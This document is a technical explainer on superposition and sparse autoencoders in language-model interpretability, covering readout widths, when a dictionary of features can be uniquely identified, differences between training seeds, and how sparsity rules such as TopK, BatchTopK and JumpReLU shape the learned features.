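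All the widths for linear readouts are sufficient, but they come from convenient inequalities, and the smallest widths that would work may be much lower. The figure of 2.6 million is useless because a layer with a million dimensions could give every feature its own dimension. The formula exceeds a million dimensions at about k = 62.

Extending Vompa's inequality to every possible set of active features and every combination of signs gives a tighter figure for all inputs. For k = 10, this figure is about 11,900, less than half of 26,000. The additional factor of k comes from the number of possible sets. There are about 10⁵³ ways to choose ten features out of a million, and the logarithm of that number, which appears in the formula, grows almost in proportion to k.

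Garg and colleagues focus mainly on small values of k, of the order of log M, which is about 14 for a million features (using the natural logarithm). Their lower bound for graded values also holds only when ε > √5 × k^(3/2)/√M. With a million features and an error ε of 0.5, k can be at most 36. The row for all inputs is therefore more informative at k = 10 than at k = 100.

In a layer of width 4,096, the formula of Garg and colleagues guarantees correct readings for up to 3 active features, and Vompa's for up to 26. Beyond these limits, accuracy declines gradually. With 100 active features in random directions, the interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. Among a million absent features, roughly 700 would then have a reading above 0.5 and look present, whereas with 30 active features almost certainly none would.

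These results differ from those of the linear toy networks, which never stored more features than they had dimensions, because the two count errors differently. Take a layer of width 26,000 with ten fully active features out of a million. Every reading is within 0.5 of the correct value, but each absent feature has a small nonzero reading. The squares of these errors add up to about 390, whereas a network that output zero for every feature would have a total squared error of 10. Training on squared error therefore rules out such a linear solution. If the features are either on or off, a cut-off at 0.5 removes all of these small errors, and a ReLU with a negative bias does something similar.

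It's hard to say which of the two linear bounds better describes a real model. Real texts aren't chosen to maximize interference, which favors the lower widths. Requiring all million features to be readable is also stricter than necessary, since a model's next layer has only as many readouts as neurons, as Garg and colleagues note. But Vompa's lower widths assume random directions, and training may produce non-random directions for features that often occur together.

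### Features that occur together

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the toy experiment with real word statistics. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words each chunk contained, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each feature is a word that is either present or absent, and the features are correlated as they are in ordinary text. The network was the ReLU version of the 2022 toy model, with fewer hidden dimensions than words.

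The model placed many related words in similar directions, which increases their interference. This interference is useful because it often points to words that are present. A chunk that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas" too, so letting "December" raise the reading for "Christmas" makes that reading more accurate on average. The twelve months form a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they usually occur with. When all the months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

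The network hardly recovers the word "Beatles" when it is the only active word, but in 81 per cent of the held-out chunks that contain it, interference from the other words improves its reconstruction. When similar words occur without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the interference that would otherwise make the network falsely reconstruct it.

Sparsity is unnecessary if the features are so strongly correlated that d independent quantities determine all of them. A linear readout can recover every feature exactly in that case, however many are active. For example, a word's own direction might supply 30 per cent of its reading and the words that accompany it the other 70 per cent. Real text comes close to this only for some words. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that linear readouts were good enough, by a fairly lenient standard, for the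 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a non-linear readout.

Training conditions affect the balance between the two mechanisms. Filtering out interference requires directions of about length 1, so the sum of all squared weights is about equal to the number of features. Exploiting correlations requires a sum of only about d. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours using correlations, and so does a very narrow layer. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words were distinct at 200 hidden dimensions and weaker at 800, but adding weight decay brought them back at 800.

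The necessary width thus depends on which features occur together as well as on how many are active. An arrangement that relies on correlations will also do worse on unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", where the words that usually appear with "Christmas" are missing. The experiment is limited because the network only reconstructs lists of words and has to use the same weights for storing and reading. Language models are also trained with weight decay and show similar clusters and circles, but that doesn't prove that the clusters and circles have the same cause in both cases.

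### Storing and computing

All these widths are for storing values and reading them back. A model must also compute new features from the stored ones, such as whether a text mentions both celery and a car, and this takes far more width. Adler and Shavit (2024), as described by Shi and colleagues, studied networks that must be able to compute any task in certain families, such as lists of N "and" combinations in any order. With a fixed number of layers and limited precision for each weight, these networks need a width of at least order √(N log N). Storing the N answers takes a width of only order log N when the number of active features is fixed. If N is a million, these widths are about 3,700 and 14, ignoring constants. The lower bound applies to a design that can handle the whole family, so a network for one particular task may need less.

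### What a one-step encoder can recover

The difference between linear and non-linear reading also matters for interpretability tools. A standard SAE's encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Each latent is therefore a linear readout followed by an increasing function, and Garg and colleagues showed that the activation function brings no real gain in this case. Even with perfect directions in its dictionary, the encoder can't reliably identify which features are active if k is too large for the layer's width.

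Some SAEs keep only the k largest readings instead of using a fixed cut-off. Their cut-off varies from input to input, so the theorem about increasing functions doesn't strictly cover them. But the encoder still ranks latents by one linear reading each, so if interference raises an absent feature's reading above a present one's, the encoder keeps the wrong latent.

Vompa suggests that this limit could explain why SAEs trained on language model activations fail at compositional generalization (handling familiar features in new combinations), as Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. He also points out that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can in principle decode iteratively over several layers, so a model could pack its features more densely than a one-step SAE can read. He calls the link to real language models speculative, and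 it is unknown how much they use such decoding.

The obvious remedy is an iterative encoder, which makes a first guess, subtracts the corresponding directions from the activation vector and uses the remainder to correct the guess. Vompa tested two kinds. Matching pursuit starts with no active latents and repeatedly adds the one that best fits the remainder. Iterative hard thresholding starts from the one-step guess, adjusts all latents together and keeps the k largest after each round. He trained SAEs with up to 32 active latents on CLIP, an image model, and on Qwen3-4B, a language model reading simple children's stories. For the language model, he replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose from its normal 1.98.

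| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 70.0% | 0.100 |
| Iterative hard thresholding, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.098 |
| Iterative hard thresholding, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 76.2% | 0.041 |

On the image model, both iterative encoders clearly improved on the one-step encoder. On the language model, matching pursuit reduced the damage by more than half, while 16 rounds of iterative hard thresholding made it worse. Variance explained did not show these differences, since it was about 99.9 per cent for every encoder on Qwen3-4B. Vompa attributes the contrast to the sizes of the latents' values. In the language model, a few values are far larger than the rest, and matching pursuit removes the largest contributions first, before they can distort the reading of smaller ones. The image model's values are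 more even, so removing the largest first helps less.

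## Why sparsity is needed to identify individual features

Even a perfect encoder is of little use for interpretability unless its dictionary contains the directions that the model uses. Researchers have to estimate those directions from activation vectors alone, and accurate reconstruction doesn't single them out. Let R be any invertible matrix with M rows and M columns. Then

f(x) = Az(x) = (AR⁻¹)(Rz(x)),

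so the dictionary AR⁻¹ with the values Rz(x) rebuilds every activation vector exactly as well as A does with z(x). There are infinitely many such matrices R.

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents tennis along a₁ = (1, 0) and cooking along a₂ = (0, 1). A text with a value of 3 for tennis and 1 for cooking has the activation vector (3, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives b₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and b₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), and the same vector is 2.83b₁ − 1.41b₂. If every text mixes tennis and cooking in varying amounts, both pairs of directions reconstruct the activation vectors exactly, and both need two non-zero values per text. Requiring all values to be zero or positive would exclude b₁ and b₂, but not every alternative. For example, the directions (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) can reconstruct any mixture of tennis and cooking with positive values.

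Sparse data make it possible to tell the two dictionaries apart. If each text is about either tennis or cooking, all activation vectors lie on two lines. The original dictionary describes (3, 0) with one non-zero value, while the rotated one needs two (2.12b₁ − 2.12b₂). Only directions along the two lines give one non-zero value for every text. The original dictionary is still sparser if a few texts cover both topics. If one text in ten does, it needs 1.1 non-zero values per text on average, compared with about 2 for the rotated one.

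The same reasoning works in superposition. Adding a third direction in the plane, say for gardening, adds a third line, and all three lines remain visible if only one feature is active at a time. If two are active at a time, the vectors fill the plane, and any two non-parallel directions can reconstruct every vector with two non-zero values. So k, the number of features active at once, has to be small compared with the layer's width.

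### Conditions for a unique dictionary

No method can recover the order of a dictionary's directions or their lengths, because doubling a direction while halving its values leaves every sum unchanged. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) uses the term "essentially unique" for a decomposition that allows no other changes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove uniqueness in this sense under two conditions:

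- No two k-sparse lists of values give the same vector. In symbols, if Au = Av and both u and v are k-sparse, then u = v. This holds exactly when any 2k of the directions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so k can be at most half the layer's width.
- The data contain every combination of k features, each with enough different values.

Any other dictionary of M directions that reconstructs all the data with at most k non-zero values per input is then the same as A, apart from the order and scale of the directions.

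The proof is easiest to picture for k = 2. Activation vectors for texts about tennis that mention Djokovic lie in one plane, and those for texts about tennis that mention Nadal lie in another. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, so with enough texts in a plane, at least two whose vectors are not parallel must use the same pair. That pair then spans the same plane. The two planes share only the tennis direction, and a combinatorial lemma shows that one of the rival dictionary's directions must lie along it. Isolating the tennis direction this way requires texts that combine tennis with at least two different concepts.

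The number of texts needed can be impractically large. With random feature values, k + 1 texts for each combination of k features are enough. That is 3 × 190 = 570 texts for 20 features taken two at a time, and about 3 × 10⁵⁴ texts for a million features taken ten at a time.

These requirements are sufficient, but real data may need far less. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) require only polynomially many combinations in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. They also allow for a dictionary that is larger than necessary and for noise, which causes a proportional error. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* cites results for random codes and a dictionary without superposition, with r directions in r dimensions. In these results, roughly r log r samples suffice if k is at most of order √r. For r = 4,096, that is about 34,000 samples, ignoring constants.

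### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues allow a rival dictionary to differ in size and in the number of active entries. They postulate that for every text x, f(x) equals Az(x) exactly, where z(x) is k-sparse and has no negative entries. As in compressed sensing, they also require that A not shrink 2k-sparse lists too much, meaning that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every such list v. This strengthens Hillar and Sommer's first condition. Peng and colleagues call the features in z atomic.

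They also assume richness, which concerns the texts on which only features from a given set of k are active. The feature values on these texts must vary so much that finitely many subspaces of dimension less than k can't contain them all. This is demanding because it must hold for every set of k features, even an unlikely combination such as cats, algebraic geometry and celery. If features could only be on or off, each set would give finitely many points, which would lie on finitely many lines, so richness would fail for any k above 1. No finite collection of texts is rich in this sense. The proof could work with a finite but enormous collection, so richness is best read as an idealization.

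Now take any other well-behaved dictionary that rebuilds every activation vector exactly, with M′ directions and at most k′ active entries. Theorem 1 implies that it is identical to the atomic dictionary, apart from order, in each of these cases:

- M′ = M and k′ = k
- k′ < k
- M′ < M and k′ < 2k

The atomic dictionary therefore has the shortest possible descriptions, and any smaller exact dictionary must use at least 2k entries on some input. For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and only one is active at a time (k = 1). A dictionary without the third direction can still rebuild it from the other two, but needs two entries instead of one, which is exactly the 2k minimum.

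For almost every choice of feature directions, the penalty for a smaller dictionary is much larger. Peng and colleagues prove that

k′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M.

In a layer of width 4,096 with a million features, removing 1 per cent of the directions forces some inputs to use at least 42 entries, and removing 10 per cent forces some to use at least 411, even if k is only 10.

The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries with longer descriptions. For example, one can replace the tennis direction with two new directions that add up to it, which gives M + 1 directions and up to k + 1 active entries. Reconstruction is still exact, so the preference for short descriptions is the only reason to reject this dictionary. The theorem also doesn't show that an exact sparse dictionary exists. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear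 representation hypothesis.

### Frequent features first

A real SAE usually has far fewer latents than the model has features, and its reconstructions are only approximate. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Sort the features by activation frequency, so that p₁ is the highest, and let an SAE have m latents. The tail mass T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all the features after the first m:

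T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M.

If the SAE's reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature i with

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C depends on k and on how precise the recovery should be, but not on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature and is active on nearly the same texts. The theorem requires the SAE to use the same k as the model. Peng and colleagues report simulations that leave some room for error in this choice.

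The proof begins with a simple dictionary that keeps the m most frequent features and drops the rest. Its average squared error is at most k × T(m), so the error of a nearly optimal SAE can't be much higher. This limits how often the SAE can reconstruct inputs badly. If feature i occurs much more often than that limit, the SAE must reconstruct most combinations containing i accurately. By a geometric lemma, it can do this only with k latents that span nearly the same subspace as the k features. Intersecting the subspaces for different combinations containing i isolates feature i, as with the two tennis planes.

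The formal guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as 1/i², the theorem guarantees, ignoring constants, √m features, or 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. Under Zipf's law, it may guarantee none. For example, with a million features and 131,072 latents, the tail mass is about twice the frequency of the most common feature, and C is greater than 1. In the simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees, which suggests better bounds are possible.

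The theory gives a reason to expect SAEs to lack latents for rare concepts. In a training set of 90 million texts, a feature that occurs in 1 of every 10 million appears in about nine. Omitting it adds error on only those nine texts, so training reduces the total error more by using the latent for something common. The lack of a latent for a rare concept is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Because a concept's frequency depends on the training texts, the obvious remedy is to train the SAE on texts where the concept is common.

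### Features that occur together

Two features can't be separated if they are always active together, however frequent they are. Suppose the texts in a collection only ever mention Romeo and Juliet together, and the two features, with directions a₁ and a₂, have the same value z in each text. Their joint contribution is za₁ + za₂ = z(a₁ + a₂), so a single latent along a₁ + a₂ can describe it. If the two values vary independently, we can find the plane that contains a₁ and a₂ from the data. But every description uses two entries, whichever pair of directions in that plane we pick, so sparsity can't be used to identify the right pair.

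The recovery principle therefore assumes that whenever feature i is active, any other feature j is inactive with probability at least ρ. The constant C grows roughly as 1/ρ when ρ is small. If Juliet is absent in only 1 per cent of the cases where Romeo appears, the guarantee requires a much higher frequency than if she is absent in half of them.

Parent and child features, such as sport and tennis, violate this assumption in one direction. Let feature i be the parent and feature j the child, so that zᵢ > 0 whenever zⱼ > 0. For any λ ≥ 0,

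zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

The right-hand side is another exact description. With λ = 0.5, a text with values of 1 for sport and 0.8 for tennis gets the new values 1.4 and 0.8, and the new tennis direction is the old one minus half the sport direction. Both latents are active on the same texts as before, so the number of active latents doesn't change, and neither reconstruction nor sparsity can determine λ.

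So one can hope to learn which texts activate the parent and the child, but not the child's direction or the parent's exact values. Peng and colleagues' third theorem guarantees that these texts can be identified for families of one parent and two children, again starting with the most frequent families. If the parent's value is always large enough, λ can also be negative, which moves part of the parent's direction into the child. At the extreme, the parent's latent stops activating on the child's texts, an effect known as feature absorption.

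### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from these theorems and tested them on the embedding models gemini-embedding-2 (width 3,072) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (width 4,096). For each model, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. The number of active latents rose from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the largest.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE have counterparts in every larger one. Two latents matched if the cosine similarity of their directions (the inner product after scaling each to length 1) was at least 0.7, and each latent could match only one other. The last column of the table compares two Gemini SAEs of the same size that were trained from different random initial weights.

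| Latents | Larger SAEs compared | Gemini: matched in all of them | Nemotron: matched in all of them | Gemini: matched in a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

Two-fifths of the latents in the smallest Gemini SAE have no match in at least one larger SAE. Chance differences between runs can't explain most of that loss, because a second run at the smallest size reproduces nearly all of the same latents. Peng and colleagues attribute such losses to latents that mix several features. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE is active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which have separate latents in the largest SAE. At 32,768 latents, chance could explain most of the loss, because a second run of the same size loses nearly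 as many matches as the larger SAEs do.

As the theory predicts, more frequent latents were more likely to persist. For SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80 to 92 per cent of cases. Persistence rates also depend on how many latents the SAE can activate. With 128 active latents instead of 32, the 4,096-latent SAEs had persistence rates of 58.7 per cent for Gemini and 63.6 per cent for Nemotron.

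The second prediction concerns SAEs trained on different texts, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that are not. Among five such training sets, pairs of SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Peng and colleagues compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, all at right angles to one another, and makes no use of sparsity. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, with a median of 1 per cent. This is another case of the rotation problem, because when several directions have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely. Principal components are therefore an easy baseline to beat, but the comparison shows that not every method finds the same directions in similar data.

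To test the third prediction, that large SAEs recover parents and children together, Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies: first letters and two-letter prefixes of words, continents and countries of cities, and biological groups from kingdoms down to genera. For each category, they picked the single latent that best identified its members in one half of the data and scored it on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some parents disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones. For example, the best Gemini latent for words beginning with "a" covered 96 per cent of "ab" words in the smallest SAE, 24 per cent at 2,048 latents and 95 per cent at 131,072.

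In the city test, Peng and colleagues had to embed questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because otherwise no SAE of any size could reliably detect the continent. A model therefore may not activate everything that is true of what a text mentions. At least in these embeddings, a city's name doesn't seem to activate a clear continent feature unless the text includes a question about the continent.

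### What a match can establish

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so only about half of a direction's squared length lies along its match. Two directions that both match a third can be at right angles to each other. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions would almost never reach 0.7, so the matches are meaningful, but a latent that persists by this standard may still have changed across sizes. The threshold can also reject genuine matches. If the sport and tennis directions are at right angles, rewriting the child with λ above about 1.02 lowers its similarity to the original direction below 0.7, although the latent is active on exactly the same texts. Peng and colleagues therefore also compared activations, and found that 59.7 per cent of the Gemini latents and 66.4 per cent of the Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096.

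Both models embed whole texts. Peng and colleagues call for tests on other representations, such as the residual stream, which is the running sum that a transformer's layers read from and add to at each token. The features and k may differ there.

Most importantly, the tests examine consequences of the postulate, which could also have other causes. For example, texts fall into recurring groups, such as recipes or football results, and a sparse method might find the same groups repeatedly even if f(x) = Az(x) were false. Peng and colleagues also matched about 11,000 latents between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs by their activations. The matches could come from features that both models represent or from patterns in the texts that any reasonable model would preserve. The results support a common structure that sparse methods can find, but they don't establish that it consists of atoms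 or determine k.

### Differences between random seeds

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the data determine the dictionary and training finds it, the seed shouldn't matter. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using larger dictionaries and another type of SAE. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order. Only 42 per cent of the latents had a counterpart in the other run. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent did. Their test for a counterpart was stricter than that of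 Peng and colleagues, because a latent's reading and writing directions both had to match at 0.7.

Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its assigned counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Even with nine runs, about 35 per cent of one run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

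The atomic theory can explain part of this. A large SAE has many latents left for rare features, for which the recovery principle gives no guarantee. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger SAEs, and the least frequent latents tended to be missing from the other runs. However, a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than latents shared by all nine runs, so frequency alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

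In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more precisely by training 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. About 52 per cent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable latents were rarer, active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. They mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

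These stability figures are more convincing because almost no latents were stable in a control with a randomly initialized GPT-2. Automatic explanations of the control's latents could still score well, so reproducibility is a more demanding test than a plausible explanation. Shi and colleagues likewise point to SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

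Extending training to 10 billion tokens reduced the share of unstable latents only to about 8 per cent. Rarity could still explain the instability if each run fills its last latents with a different selection of rare features. About 1,600 latents were unstable in the main experiment. If each run drew them at random from a pool of real features, a reappearance rate of at most 5 per cent would require a pool of at least 32,000 features, which a language model could plausibly have.

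Gerasimov and colleagues favour a geometric explanation. The unstable directions from different runs occupied nearly the same subspace, so the runs seemed to divide up a shared region differently. To show how this can happen, they generated synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, with eight active at a time. Of these features, 80 had ordinary directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these 20 features violate both Hillar and Sommer's first condition and the postulate of Peng and colleagues.

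It's unclear how much of the instability in GPT-2 has this cause. The unstable directions there effectively fill about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, far more than the two of a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way. The share of unstable latents also depends on the SAE's type and settings. It was 5 per cent with 32 active latents per token and 12 per cent with 80. SAEs that penalize activity instead of fixing the number of active latents had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

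In the synthetic data, Gerasimov and colleagues still recovered some of the 20 original directions by selecting the inputs on which only one unstable latent was active and clustering them. On these inputs, the part of the activation vector that lies in the plane comes mostly from a single feature, so the data again fall along separate lines, as in the tennis and cooking example.

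## How sparse autoencoders set the number of active features, and what a wrong setting does

The recovery principle assumes that the SAE uses the model's own k, but researchers have to choose a setting without knowing that k. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that a wrong choice puts wrong directions into the dictionary, which is worse than making the descriptions too short or too long.

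### From activation vector to reconstruction

In symbols, most SAEs have the same four parts:

- The encoder turns the activation vector f(x) into one reading per latent, v = W(f(x) − b) + c. W is a matrix with one row for each latent, b is a constant vector and c is a list of biases.
- The sparsity rule sets most of the readings to zero. What remains is h, the list of latent values.
- The decoder gives the reconstruction f̂(x) = Dh + b, where the columns of D are the latents' directions.
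- The loss is the squared error ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖², averaged over many tokens. Under some rules it also includes a penalty on h.

In large SAEs, many latents stop activating altogether during training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that up to 90 per cent of latents could die this way. They added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, and they started the encoder as a copy of the decoder. With these changes, only 7 per cent of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

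### Four sparsity rules

The oldest of the common rules combines a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of all latent values to the loss. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 and a latent points in exactly its direction. If the latent's value is w, the loss is (1 − w)² + λw, which is lowest at w = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9 instead of 1, and features with a value below 0.1 get a latent value of 0. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that this shrinkage makes every active feature look weaker than it is. The L1 rule allows any number of active latents per token, and researchers must train the SAE to find out which L0 a given λ produces.

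Gao and colleagues instead used TopK, which keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly, and it needs no penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. But it gives every token the same number of active latents, even a comma. A latent can also drop out when its own reading has hardly changed, because other latents' readings have risen above it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies this effect with paraphrases, where a latent just above the cut-off for one wording can fall below it for another, although the meaning is the same.

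*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of B tokens and keeps the B × k largest readings. A complex token can then have more than k active latents and a simple one fewer. During training, a token's latents depend on which other tokens are in the batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a fixed threshold replaces the ranking after training to avoid this dependence. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), BatchTopK implicitly assumes that each token's number of active latents is drawn independently from the same distribution, which doesn't fit a number that grows along a text.

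JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. Training sets the thresholds along with the other weights, using an approximate gradient for values close to a threshold. The loss penalizes the number of active latents (L0) or a smooth approximation of it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) criticizes JumpReLU because reaching a particular L0 takes extensive tuning, which has led researchers to directly compare SAEs with quite different L0 values.

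Suppose four latents have readings of 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 and 1.2 on one token and 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on another. A ReLU alone keeps three values on the first token and four on the second. TopK with k = 2 keeps two on each. BatchTopK with k = 2 keeps the four largest of all eight readings, which are three on the first token and one on the second. JumpReLU with thresholds of 1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 for the four latents, respectively, keeps 2.1 and 0.4 on the first token and nothing on the second.

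| Rule | What researchers set | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | the penalty λ on latent values | any number |
| TopK | k | exactly k |
| BatchTopK | the average k | varies around k |
| JumpReLU | the penalty on active latents | any number, with a learned threshold for each latent |

### The concepts that each rule can detect

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sparsity rule also restricts which inputs can activate a latent. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent is active when its reading exceeds a fixed value, so the inputs that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can match a concept only if one flat boundary separates the concept's activation vectors from all others, which is impossible when those vectors lie in the middle of a cloud of other vectors.

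TopK keeps only the k latents with the highest readings. Ignoring biases, doubling an activation vector doubles every reading and leaves their order unchanged, so the ranking depends only on the vector's direction. Using TopK therefore means assuming that concepts differ in direction. Using a fixed k also means assuming that all concepts need the same number of latents, but a language model may represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, and the truth of a statement along a single direction.

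In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic clusters of points. When concepts had different numbers of dimensions, TopK had a high error on those with more than k. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted the number of active latents to some extent, but they failed on clusters that no flat boundary could separate. The same limitations appeared in an image model and in a small language model trained on formal languages.

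They also built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latent values depend on the distance between an activation vector and a set of learned points. These values must be non-negative and add up to 1, which leaves few non-zero values on some inputs and many on others. SpaDE handled both kinds of difficult cluster. The synthetic clusters were designed to violate the rules' assumptions, so the tests show that the failures can happen but not how common they are in language models.

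### How a low k merges two features

A limit on active latents can change the dictionary even when every feature is a simple direction. Suppose again that tennis has the direction (1, 0) and cooking has the direction (0, 1), each with a value of 0 or 1. Tennis occurs alone in 40 per cent of texts, cooking alone in 20 per cent, and both in the remaining 40 per cent. The average number of active features per text is 0.4 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4.

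We compare two dictionaries with two latents each. The true dictionary contains the two feature directions. The merged one contains the tennis direction and the normalized sum of both directions, (0.71, 0.71). We assume the encoder finds the best non-negative latent values. This gives the following squared errors.

| Text | Share of texts | True, k = 1 | Merged, k = 1 | True, k = 2 | Merged, k = 2 |
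|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis only | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking only | 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With k = 1, the true dictionary can represent only one of the two topics in a text about both. The merged dictionary represents such a text perfectly and does badly only on cooking alone, where the closest it can get to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). Training with k = 1 therefore favours the merged latent, although the model has no such feature. Turning the merged latent 7 degrees towards cooking reduces the error slightly further, to about 0.088. With k = 2, the true dictionary represents every text perfectly, but the merged one still can't represent cooking alone, because that would take a negative amount of tennis.

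The other rules have the same problem. With BatchTopK, an average of 1.4 latents per text is enough for the true dictionary to reconstruct everything, but below an average of 1.3, the merged dictionary has the lower error. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the merged dictionary has the lower total loss once λ exceeds 0.25, because it uses only one latent per text. With an L1 penalty, the threshold is about 0.39, partly because one latent with a value of 1.41 incurs a smaller penalty than two latents with a value of 1 each.

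### Toy models with a known answer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether trained SAEs behave this way, using synthetic data with known features. In their smallest experiment, five perpendicular features were each active on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the feature they were all correlated with, even though training started from the true dictionary.

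When the correlation was negative, the latents acquired a negative component instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect these to be common in SAEs for language, since most subjects rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature. Stronger correlations and a lower L0 both caused more mixing, while uncorrelated features did not mix. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

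They also prove that the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than k active features. The theorem covers TopK SAEs that have perpendicular features, no biases and an encoder that uses the dictionary's own directions. Suppose features i and j are both active, but TopK keeps only latent i. Changing latent i's direction from aᵢ to aᵢ + εaⱼ, rescaled to length 1, reduces the squared error on such inputs by about 2εzᵢzⱼ. On all other inputs the error grows at most in proportion to ε², so a small enough ε always reduces the total. Gradient descent therefore won't settle at the true dictionary, even if it starts there.

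The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It implies a positive ε for every pair of features that sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The mismatch is probably due to the constant b, which the theorem omits. Because b can supply the average of whatever the limit cuts off, mixing helps only if one feature predicts an above-average or below-average amount of another.

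The tennis and cooking example shows the effect of this constant. The two topics are negatively correlated, because they occur together in 40 per cent of texts but would do so in 48 per cent (0.8 × 0.6) if they were independent. If b = (0, 1), the latents (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71) reconstruct every text perfectly with k = 1. The second latent contains a negative amount of cooking, as in the trained SAEs.

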